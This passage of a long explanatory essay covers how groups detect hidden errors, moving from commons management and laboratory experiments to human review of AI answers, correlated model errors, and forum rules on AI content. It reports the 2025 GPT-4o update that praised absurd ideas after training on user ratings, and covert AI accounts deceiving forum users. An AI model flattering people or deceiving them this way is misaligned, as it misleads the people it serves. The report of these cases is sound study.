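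Inshore fishers complained of poor catches during the 1980s, but cold water keeping the cod away from the shore could also have explained them. Government scientists did not sharply lower their estimates until 1989. Villagers could not settle the question themselves. They also could not exclude the trawlers, so better information alone might not have saved the fishery. The trap lotteries could run well every year even as the stock collapsed. Users in Raymond Basin learned from outside measurements how much they had to cut, while people in Newfoundland took reassurance from the official figures that they could go on fishing.

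### A laboratory commons in full view

In a real basin or fishery, several things are usually hidden at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the damage. Researchers in a laboratory can hide one thing at a time. The best starting point is the experiment in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 1992), where players could see nearly everything in the eight-person token game described earlier, with its safe investment and shared resource.

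Each token earned 5 cents in the safe investment. The shared resource paid the group a total of 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents for *X* tokens, divided in proportion to what each player had put in. The group therefore earned 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents more than it would have by leaving those tokens in the safe investment. This gain peaks at 324 cents with 36 tokens, but is only 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum, at the 64 tokens that standard theory predicts. Players knew the formula and the group's total. In the sessions with penalties, they could also see what each player had done, but players were identified only by number.

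With 25 tokens each, groups that could neither talk nor fine one another earned 21 per cent of the maximum gain. The table shows how this changed when they could.

| | Share of maximum gain | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no penalties | 21% | 21% |
| Penalties only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion only | 55% | 55% |
| One discussion and imposed penalties | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion and penalties the group chose | 93% | 90% |

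Penalties without discussion left players worse off than no penalties, because they spent so much on fining each other, sometimes in revenge. Groups that talked first and then chose their own penalties hardly needed them. These groups had decided to adopt penalties, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Discussion also works less well when people can do more damage. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, reports that groups with small endowments earned close to 100 per cent of the best possible return, while those with larger endowments earned about 60 per cent. Later researchers have questioned whether penalties add anything. In the *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* experiment, informal agreements increased cooperation, but peer penalties did not, with or without discussion.

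### When the size of the pool is uncertain

Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, hid the size of a common pool from the people drawing on it. Members of a group privately asked for points from the pool. If their requests added up to no more than the pool held, everyone got what they had asked for. Otherwise nobody got anything. The researchers drew the pool's size at random in each of 30 separate trials, and the players knew only its range.

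As the range of possible pool sizes widened, players overestimated the pool, asked for more and expected the others to ask for more too. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014), in *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, point out that asking for more can be sensible rather than greedy when each trial stands alone, so that a group that asks for too much loses nothing beyond that trial. Suppose the pool holds between 270 and 730 tokens, with every amount equally likely. A group that asks for *R* tokens in total gets them with probability (730 − *R*)/460, so its expected return is highest at *R* = 365. If the range widens to between 150 and 850, the best request rises to 425, even though the average pool is still 500.

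Because people use real commons over time, Botelho and colleagues had 114 students, in groups of six, play games of up to ten periods in which asking for too much ended the game. With the wide range, each player could safely ask for 25 tokens every period, because the group's total would never exceed the range's minimum of 150. Each player would then collect 250 tokens over ten periods, 91 per cent of the best expected result.

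None of the groups settled on this plan. With the wide range, 55 per cent of the 300 games ended in the first period, and only one lasted all ten. The groups that failed in the first period had asked for an average of 688 tokens from a pool that averaged 500. Narrowing the range to between 270 and 730 helped a little, but 46 per cent of the 270 games still ended in the first period, and seven lasted all ten.

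The players could not talk, so a group that could discuss a limit might well do better. But hiding the state of the resource still makes it harder for a group to set one, because members who want to take more can always believe that there is more to take, an excuse that the Raymond Basin report removed.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg let players talk but hid the link between their choices and the harm. They put 400 students in groups of ten, and each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of how much they would give.

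| | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold known, loss known | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold known, loss between €10 and €20 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss known | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Players coped well with not knowing how bad the loss would be. When they didn't know where it would begin, most broke their promises.

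The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, making 135, a player who leaves out the five expensive chips saves €5 but brings about the €15 loss, so the player is better off keeping the promise. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays. A €1 chip therefore returns €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole, which turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

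Members are less committed when they cannot see how their own use affects the resource. They can agree on a target and still have good reason to doubt that their own restraint will make any difference. In the field, blame is also harder to assign. When a West Basin well turned salty, nobody could say whose pumping had caused it.

More precise science about where a threshold lies helps only if it leaves very little uncertainty. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, no groups avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40 per cent did when it lay between 145 and 155. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes these results and tests whether a warning halfway through can help a group avoid the loss. The 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds, with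 a threshold that was either $120 or drawn at random from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that the range had narrowed.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to between $84 and $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to between $108 and $132 | $124 | 70% |

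The narrower warning raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning gave the $22 per player that would have made them completely safe.

*Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments and likewise reports that people generally contribute too little or take too much when they don't know a threshold. Findings differ on whether knowing the odds helps.

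The California pumpers seem to have avoided this problem. The safe yield of Raymond Basin was only an estimate, and in 1955 the court raised the limit from 21,900 to 30,622 acre-feet. But the judgment set a definite legal limit, so a pumper who exceeded it would face the court whether or not the extra water harmed the basin.

### When penalties hit the wrong people

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students play in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 20 points or give them up so that all three members received 10 each. If everyone gave, each earned 30 points instead of 20. In half of the sessions, the record of who had given was accurate. In the other half, a contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing as a failure to contribute, and players knew this.

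Some groups could also penalise members after seeing the record. An ordinary penalty took 3 points from the offender for each point the punisher spent, and a severe one took 6.

| | Accurate record: share contributing / average earnings | Faulty record: share contributing / average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 28% / 22.8 | 20% / 22.0 |
| Ordinary penalties | 62% / 23.7 | 48% / 19.1 |
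| Severe penalties | 88% / 25.5 | 80% / 23.5 |

When the record was faulty, ordinary penalties more than doubled contributions but left people poorer than they would have been without penalties. The contribution rate of 48 per cent would have given players average earnings of 24.8 points, but they lost nearly 6 points a round to giving and receiving penalties. Severe penalties increased cooperation enough to offset these losses, so earnings were about the same as with no penalties. The difference in earnings between ordinary penalties and none is somewhat uncertain, since it was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler test of group averages.

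One problem was that contributors who received penalties became less likely to contribute in the next round. If all three members contribute, there is a 27 per cent chance in any round that at least one is wrongly recorded as not contributing. "No contribution" records also become less reliable as more players contribute. When 48 per cent of players contribute, only about 8 per cent of these records are false. When 95 per cent do, about 66 per cent are false, because there are so few real non-contributors. A group with high contribution rates and a slightly faulty record would therefore mostly punish people who had contributed.

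Hidden conduct is harder to monitor and sanction, and it also makes honest agreement harder. *Role of Information in Governing* (2013) reports experiments in which groups that could see less of what their members did had more trouble developing effective arrangements, even when they could talk.

One remedy is to make punishment a joint decision. In Ambrus and Greiner (2019), *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, groups that decided by majority vote whether to penalise a member cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, whether records were accurate or faulty. The vote seems to have worked mainly by stopping people from punishing members who had done their share. Ostrom's irrigators similarly took disputes to their own court instead of settling them at the gate.

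### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, described a similar problem in ordinary trade. Buyers can judge some qualities before they pay, such as a coat's colour, and others only by use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use without expensive extra information. Goods with these qualities are now called credence goods. A patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. A driver whose car runs well after a repair can't tell whether it needed the new part.

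The seller often knows much more than the buyer, so a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that the work was good. Reputation still helps, because a garage that relies on regular customers could lose business if one of them gets a second opinion. Customers can also have one person diagnose the problem and another repair it, so that whoever says a part is broken doesn't profit from replacing it. A warranty goes further by making the seller pay if the repair fails.

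In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) compared several of these safeguards in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved results greatly. Neither letting buyers verify which service they had received nor letting sellers build reputations helped much. Liability could work because buyers found out whether their problem had gone away. It would do much less to prevent needless operations, because the patient sees no failure to complain about.

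Some trades test their members' goods. Under an English statute of 1300, wardens of the London goldsmiths' guild assayed silver before its maker could sell it, and marked what passed with a leopard's head. The wardens were goldsmiths too, and every honest maker stood to lose if buyers stopped trusting silver. Other trades inspect how their members work, because the product doesn't show it. Nobody can tell by tasting a carrot whether the farmer used pesticide, so in some places small organic farmers visit and certify one another's farms. In both cases, members of the trade check one another for things that ordinary customers would never see.

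This research suggests that the ten purchasing colleagues should start with measurement instead of penalties, though that is an inference from basins, laboratories and other trades, since none of the research involved AI users. Someone they all trust could keep the tally of random checks described earlier and publish it, as the engineers published a safe yield for Raymond Basin. The colleagues could then set a definite rule, such as noting the page for every renewal date, so that they could judge compliance without tracing a particular loss to an unchecked answer. A missing note might be an oversight, so the group should decide on any real penalty. State engineers and a court-appointed watermaster did much of this work for the pumpers, but the colleagues would have to find the hours themselves or persuade their employer to pay for them.

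## Whether groups of users can detect AI errors

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the ten purchasing colleagues would miss most wrong answers in the course of their work, so they would still need a tally of random checks. People who review AI output, including experts, usually miss more than half of the errors that researchers plant in it. Ten readers catch more errors than one only if they don't all miss the same ones.

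### How an error stays unknown

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 per cent contained a mistake that could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The American radio network NPR covered the test in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

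Anthropic's Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report. The dates would have looked ordinary to a voter. If she registered before the real deadline, she would never discover the mistake. Otherwise, she might discover it only when she tried to vote, and by then she might not remember where the date came from.

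Her neighbours might not believe a warning either, because their own chatbots could have given them the right date. Gardner reports that a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of those from Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth of those from ChatGPT. In Spanish, 32 per cent of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that its own comparison found similar answers on the web.

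Good writing makes errors harder to suspect. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 legal questions to 15 models without internet access. They scored the written answers for directness (how directly they addressed the question) and correctness (how well they agreed with an expert's answer). Models that scored higher on directness tended to score lower on correctness. Qwen2.5 72B, the most direct, scored 0.82 for directness and 0.34 for correctness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 and 0.45. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones. A client who judged the answers by their directness might well have chosen the less accurate model.

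Models also change without notice, and a person who asks a question once has nothing to compare the answer with. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, researchers put more than 12,000 questions about the election to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses. Zhao (2025) reports in *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* that the responses shifted with model updates and with events. For example, according to Fortune (2025), after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as a candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and associated Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers could see this because they kept asking the same questions. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for making such monitoring permanent.

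A group cannot simply adopt a published error rate, because the rates depend heavily on what the testers asked and what they counted. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested routine voter questions twice. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader test by the company Forum AI.

| Test | Answers with a factual error |
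|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Google AI, routine voter questions, autumn 2025 | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| The same two services, early 2026 | 0% |
| Four chatbots, election questions, published May 2026 | nearly 36% |
| Seven AI services, voting logistics, October 2026 | 13.9% wrong or outdated |

The zero is based on 402 answers, at least 79 of which were only lists of links and so contained almost no claims that could be wrong.

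### How often people spot a wrong answer

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen beside the assistant's answer. Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. In the lock example, the buyer needed installation within a week, but the assistant proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

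Participants could accept an answer or write down what they wanted changed. They correctly described the broken requirement for 38 per cent of the faulty answers. The figure was 30 per cent among those the assistant had first asked two questions about their preferences, although that difference could be due to chance. Other effects of the questions were clearer. People who had answered them spent 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent. They were also less likely to report an error in a part of the answer related to a question (23 per cent) than in an unrelated part (37 per cent). They seem to have checked the delivery time less carefully after telling the assistant how they wanted the lock installed.

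These conditions made errors easier to detect, because participants could find every one by comparing two texts on one screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a factual error that contradicted a source the reader had to open. With so few people, the true share who would catch the factual error could be anywhere from almost none to about 24 per cent. A wrong renewal date is also the harder kind of error, which readers have to open a source to find.

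People's own accounts suggest they are more careful than this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI in daily life, but they opened a source for fewer than half of the answers.

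People cannot count the errors they miss. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 per cent of users said they had encountered hallucinations, plausible statements that an AI model has made up, while 18 per cent said they had not and 14 per cent were unsure. More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations recognised them by the poor quality of the content, which would not help them spot a well-written mistake.

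Research on reliance has mostly studied beginners, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Recent work suggests that experts can also miss errors in their own subject. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 per cent of the planted errors. They caught 29 per cent of the ratings that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. Missing information is even harder to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites another study, in which medical trainees correctly judged whether AI output contained a hallucination 55 per cent of the time, and 44 per cent of the time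 in complex cases.

Telling experts what to look for seems to help. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scholars judged AI answers in their own fields. At first, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination, and they caught invented citations only by luck, such as when one scholar noticed a mistake in their own name. After the researchers gave them a list of error types, hallucinations were among the errors they identified most often. The purchasing office's list of known failures could likewise help readers know to check the renewal date first.

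People also do not always act on the errors they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21 per cent of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17 per cent after seeing a correct one, so recognising the error changed little. Participants in the smart-lock experiment accepted the faulty paragraph in 24 per cent of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem. If a colleague corrects a date in her own letter and tells no one, she avoids the harm, but the other nine do not learn of the error.

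### What one noticed error says about 200 answers

Suppose the office receives 200 AI answers, 10 of them wrong, and its members notice a wrong answer one time in ten. They can expect to notice one of the 10. If they assume they noticed every error, they will put the error rate at 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, when it is 5 per cent.

Now suppose a colleague picks 20 of the answers at random and checks each one against the contracts. She also finds one error on average, but she knows how many answers she checked.

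| | Noticing errors during work | Checking 20 answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Number of answers behind that figure | 200 | 20 |
| Estimated error rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance of finding no errors at all | 35% | 34% |

Both methods turn up the same number of errors and are equally likely to turn up none. Random checking gives the right error rate because the number of answers checked is known. In ordinary work, the share of answers in which members notice an error is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they notice. If they notice errors in 0.5 per cent of answers, the error rate could be 0.5 per cent if they notice every error, 5 per cent if they notice one in ten, or 50 per cent if they notice one in a hundred. Members can't tell which is true from ordinary work alone, but they can with a random check, which also shows what share of errors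 they miss. If the check finds errors in 5 per cent of answers and members noticed them in only 0.5 per cent, they are missing nine errors in ten.

However, an estimate from 20 checks is right only on average. Finding one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate from well below 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. If each of the ten colleagues receives 200 answers and checks 20 of them, their 200 checks will turn up about ten errors and narrow the range to roughly 2 to 9 per cent. At 12 minutes a check, that takes each person four hours. They also have to check the answers against the contract, because someone who only rereads them will notice one in ten of the errors, as before, and will probably report no errors.

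### Ten readers with the same blind spot

Pooling can also raise the share of errors that somebody notices. If ten members read the same wrong answer and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing, all ten will miss it 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so at least one will catch it 65 per cent of the time. If all ten tend to miss exactly the same errors, the group catches 10 per cent of them, no more than one person would. The rate in an office would be lower than 65 per cent, because most answers there have a single reader.

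Most groups probably fall between these extremes, because some errors are easy for everyone to catch and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of the tool's errors are absurd and the rest are wrong dates. Each colleague catches half of the absurd errors and none of the wrong dates, which again makes one error in ten. Together, the ten colleagues catch practically all the absurd errors, or about 20 per cent of all errors. Ten more colleagues of the same kind would catch almost nothing new, but one person who checked the contracts could find the wrong dates.

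Two colleagues can roughly estimate how many errors they are missing by checking the same answers separately and comparing their lists, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose one finds five errors, the other finds four, and two are on both lists. The second colleague caught two of the first one's five, or 40 per cent. If her four finds are 40 per cent of all the errors, there are about ten. But the estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same errors. If both see only the absurd ones, for example, they may list the same four and conclude that they have found them all.

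This research mostly reports averages, so it leaves open how often human reviewers of AI output miss the same errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports one encouraging result. When experts and AI models listed the limitations of cancer studies, the experts generally named different, complementary limitations, while the models tended to name the same ones.

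### A second model as a cross-check

A busy office may prefer to check an answer with another company's model because that takes less time than opening a contract. But different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models tested on questions that were mostly harder to guess, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, but so were accurate models from different companies.

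Shared errors can also distort a tally of errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading a weaker one overstates the weaker model's accuracy, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An office that used a stronger model for its random checks would therefore tend to underestimate the error rate.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models judge the same claims and found that pairs wrongly agreed on 13.3 per cent of the false ones. The correlation between their errors was 0.25. If two models each miss 20 per cent of false claims, a correlation of that size doubles the share that both miss, from the 4 per cent expected with independent errors to 8 per cent.

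When models got a multiple-choice question on Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a user who does not know which model is best would gain from it, and Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is a little too strong. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

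A second review by a different model is still somewhat better than one by the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the share of all reported defects that appeared in both of two AI reviews of the same work. The share was 52 per cent when one model wrote both reviews and 37 to 46 per cent when different models wrote them. Instructions also matter. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12 per cent of the errors in scientific manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review and 22 per cent when told to verify the contents. In the ordinary review, neither model caught any case where the text reversed a trend.

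The larger gain comes from combining different kinds of check. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of AI systems that carry out clinical tasks. A program with fixed rules caught 71 per cent of them, a majority of AI judges caught 87 per cent, and the two together caught 97 per cent. The 3 per cent that both missed is close to the 4 per cent expected if their misses were independent (29 per cent of 13 per cent), so they seem to have had almost no weaknesses in common. People and models can complement each other similarly. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged more faults of clinical reasoning than the AI checkers did, but fewer faults of wording. For the office, a simple program that searches each contract for dates might help more than a third chatbot.

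### When users noticed that a model had changed

Users have sometimes detected a fault in a model before its developer acknowledged it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Within two days, users were posting examples of it praising absurd ideas, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

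The company's post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained the cause. The company had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. So users' ratings probably contributed to the fault that users' complaints exposed. People who rate a single answer may enjoy its praise, but they can tell that the praise is meaningless when they see strangers receive it for terrible ideas.

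In the summer of 2025, some Claude users complained that its answers had become worse, while others saw nothing wrong. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping software faults. The earliest began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. An unrelated change on 29 August sharply increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. The system tended to keep sending the same person's follow-up requests to the wrong server, which helps explain why users' experiences differed so much.

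Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual grumbling, but they persisted, and it began to investigate in late August. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Six weeks passed between the first fault and the public explanation. Another of the faults, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, was easy to recognize as a fault, and Anthropic removed it about a week after it began. Some users were right that something had changed but had no way to find out what, and they suspected the company of lowering quality to save computing power at busy times, which it denied.

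Complaints can also be mistaken, and a careless test can seem to confirm them. In 2023 many users said that GPT-4 was getting worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, suggested that people who use a model heavily start to notice flaws they had overlooked. Then Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The earlier version called nearly every number prime and the later one called nearly every number not prime, so neither could tell the difference. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test did not show that it had lost an ability. An office could make a similar mistake if it retested its tool only on contracts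 the tool had once got right.

Around 2 February 2026, while the outside group States United was collecting Google AI's answers to voters' questions, the AI began returning lists of links instead of written summaries. The summaries came back on some later days. Spot checks suggested that other topics still got summaries, so users who asked only about those topics could have missed the change. When the researchers asked Google's AI for the reason, it cited both accuracy and making search more profitable, but a chatbot's account of its maker's decisions is weak evidence.

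Users can see flattery and stray Thai characters in the answer itself, and these errors reached many people at about the same time. Neither was true of the wrong voting deadlines, so the testers had to put the same questions to every service and check the answers against the facts to find them. Errors in renewal dates are much more like wrong voting deadlines than like flattery, so the office should not expect a public outcry to warn it.

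### Whether better models solve the problem

If the office's tool made one error in 200 answers instead of ten, the colleagues would be better off even if they never noticed that error, because they now miss nine of the ten. On any fixed task, a tenfold reduction in errors helps more than a great deal of vigilance.

But they would know less about where the tool still fails. If 0.5 per cent of answers are wrong and members notice one error in ten, they would notice one error in every 2,000 answers, too few to reveal a pattern. Random checks would also find fewer errors. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one takes 59 checks when the error rate is 5 per cent, and about 600 when it is 0.5 per cent. At 12 minutes each, those checks would take about 12 hours and 120 hours respectively. This matters most if the colleagues respond to the better tool by giving it harder or more important work,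 because its record on easy questions is little guide to how well it will do that work.

Suspicion is also less useful when errors are rare. The experts in *EduPanel* who caught 44 per cent of the planted errors also raised false alarms about 10 per cent of the correct ratings. At those rates, an office that received 200 answers, 10 of them wrong, would rightly suspect about 4 and wrongly suspect 19. If one answer in 200 were wrong, the office would wrongly suspect about 20 and have a 44 per cent chance of catching the error. Colleagues who check 20 suspicious answers and find them all correct may reasonably stop checking.

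The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. States United found no false statements in its second round of tests, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. A reader who doesn't already know the candidates cannot tell that one is missing. More accurate models also share more of their errors, so asking a second model is likely to catch a smaller proportion of the remaining errors.

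Ten people cannot easily make 600 checks for every kind of question. Thirty offices that use the same tool could do it with 20 checks each per kind, if they ask similar questions and get the same version of the model.

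## Rules and penalties that communities have set for AI output

Large online communities have had to decide in public how to handle AI output. Most of their rules concern where a contribution came from, whether the contributor admits to using AI, or how little work went into it, rather than whether it contains errors. Volunteers who read many posts a day hope to recognise these things quickly, whereas checking whether an answer is true can take an hour. That makes the rules practical, but the purchasing office can't use them to decide when to trust its tool.

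### Reddit's AI bans

Reddit is made up of discussion forums called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write the rules, remove posts and ban people. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of about 100,000 English-language subreddits in November 2024 and found 4,458 that concerned AI. They used a language model to label these rules, after checking its labels against their own. Each rule could have several labels. Most of the rules gave no reason.

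| What the rule does, or the reason it gives | Share of the AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55.2% |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24.2% |
| Explicitly allows some AI use | 18.5% |
| Requires disclosure | 18.0% |
| Reason: low quality | 13.2% |
| Reason: inauthentic | 11.9% |
| Reason: low effort | 11.1% |
| Reason: inaccurate | 0.8% |

Only about 37 of the rules mentioned inaccuracy, partly because 57 per cent of all the rules concerned images or art, where "wrong" often has no clear meaning. A rule much closer to what an office needs came from a salsa recipe forum, which let members post a recipe written by AI if they first made the salsa and photographed it.

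Few subreddits had written AI rules. Among subreddits that existed in both July 2023 and November 2024, the share with such rules rose from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent between those dates. Among the largest 1 per cent of subreddits, it rose from 8.4 to 17.1 per cent. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities write rules after a dispute, so a small group whose members agree may never need them. The count leaves out norms that people pass on in conversation, such as the advice on judging the quality of AI images that Liu and colleagues found in creative forums.

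Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but in March 2026 Reddit announced that it would label automated accounts, remove more spam and selectively check that accounts belong to people, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Company policy still allows posts written with AI, as Dataconomy notes, so each forum decides for itself whether to accept them.

Moderators are also starting to use AI to enforce rules. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a forum's rule. Moderators choose whether it flags posts or removes them, and they can test a rule on old posts first and read logs of its actions. By August 2026, Reddit had tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities and offered it to new forums, with a wider release due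 later in the year. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderators do more than apply written rules. They also discuss hard cases with each other and hear appeals, and a forum could lose those discussions and appeals if it lets a model decide.

Nobody can reliably tell where a text came from, and a faster judge does not solve that problem. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum that required people to disclose AI use, announced that researchers had secretly run 13 AI accounts there, including one that posed as a rape victim. The moderators knew about the accounts only because the researchers had told them.

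Moderators who can't reliably detect AI use may ban things that are easier to detect. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the forum r/opensource banned all projects that involve AI, along with posts in languages other than English. The moderators explained the language rule by writing, "We cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated." Projects now also have to be at least a year old and have several contributors. A programmer who used no AI but posted in Portuguese would still break the new rules.

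The forum r/RealOrAI, where people judge together whether pictures and recordings are AI-made, has a fairer rule. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), anyone who calls something AI-generated must explain why, which gives others a claim they can dispute.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

The programmers' site Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Its moderators explained that the answers had "a high rate of being incorrect", according to *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022). However, the rule applies to answers based on whether AI was used, not whether they are correct. Stack Overflow's current *Policy* (2026) covers all generative AI and even forbids using it to reword an answer that a person wrote.

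The penalties increase with repetition. Under Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, an AI-generated answer will probably be deleted, along with any reputation points it earned. The user may then get a warning, and users who do it again face suspension. Taking back the points fits Ostrom's second principle, since users should not get credit for work they didn't do.

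A dispute followed over what evidence moderators needed to remove an answer. At the end of May 2023, the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing answers merely because they looked AI-generated, arguing that detection was producing too many false accusations and driving away real contributors. Moderators across the company's network of sites went on strike in June, complaining that the company had imposed the change over their objections. The strike ended in early August, after the two sides negotiated what kinds of evidence moderators could act on.

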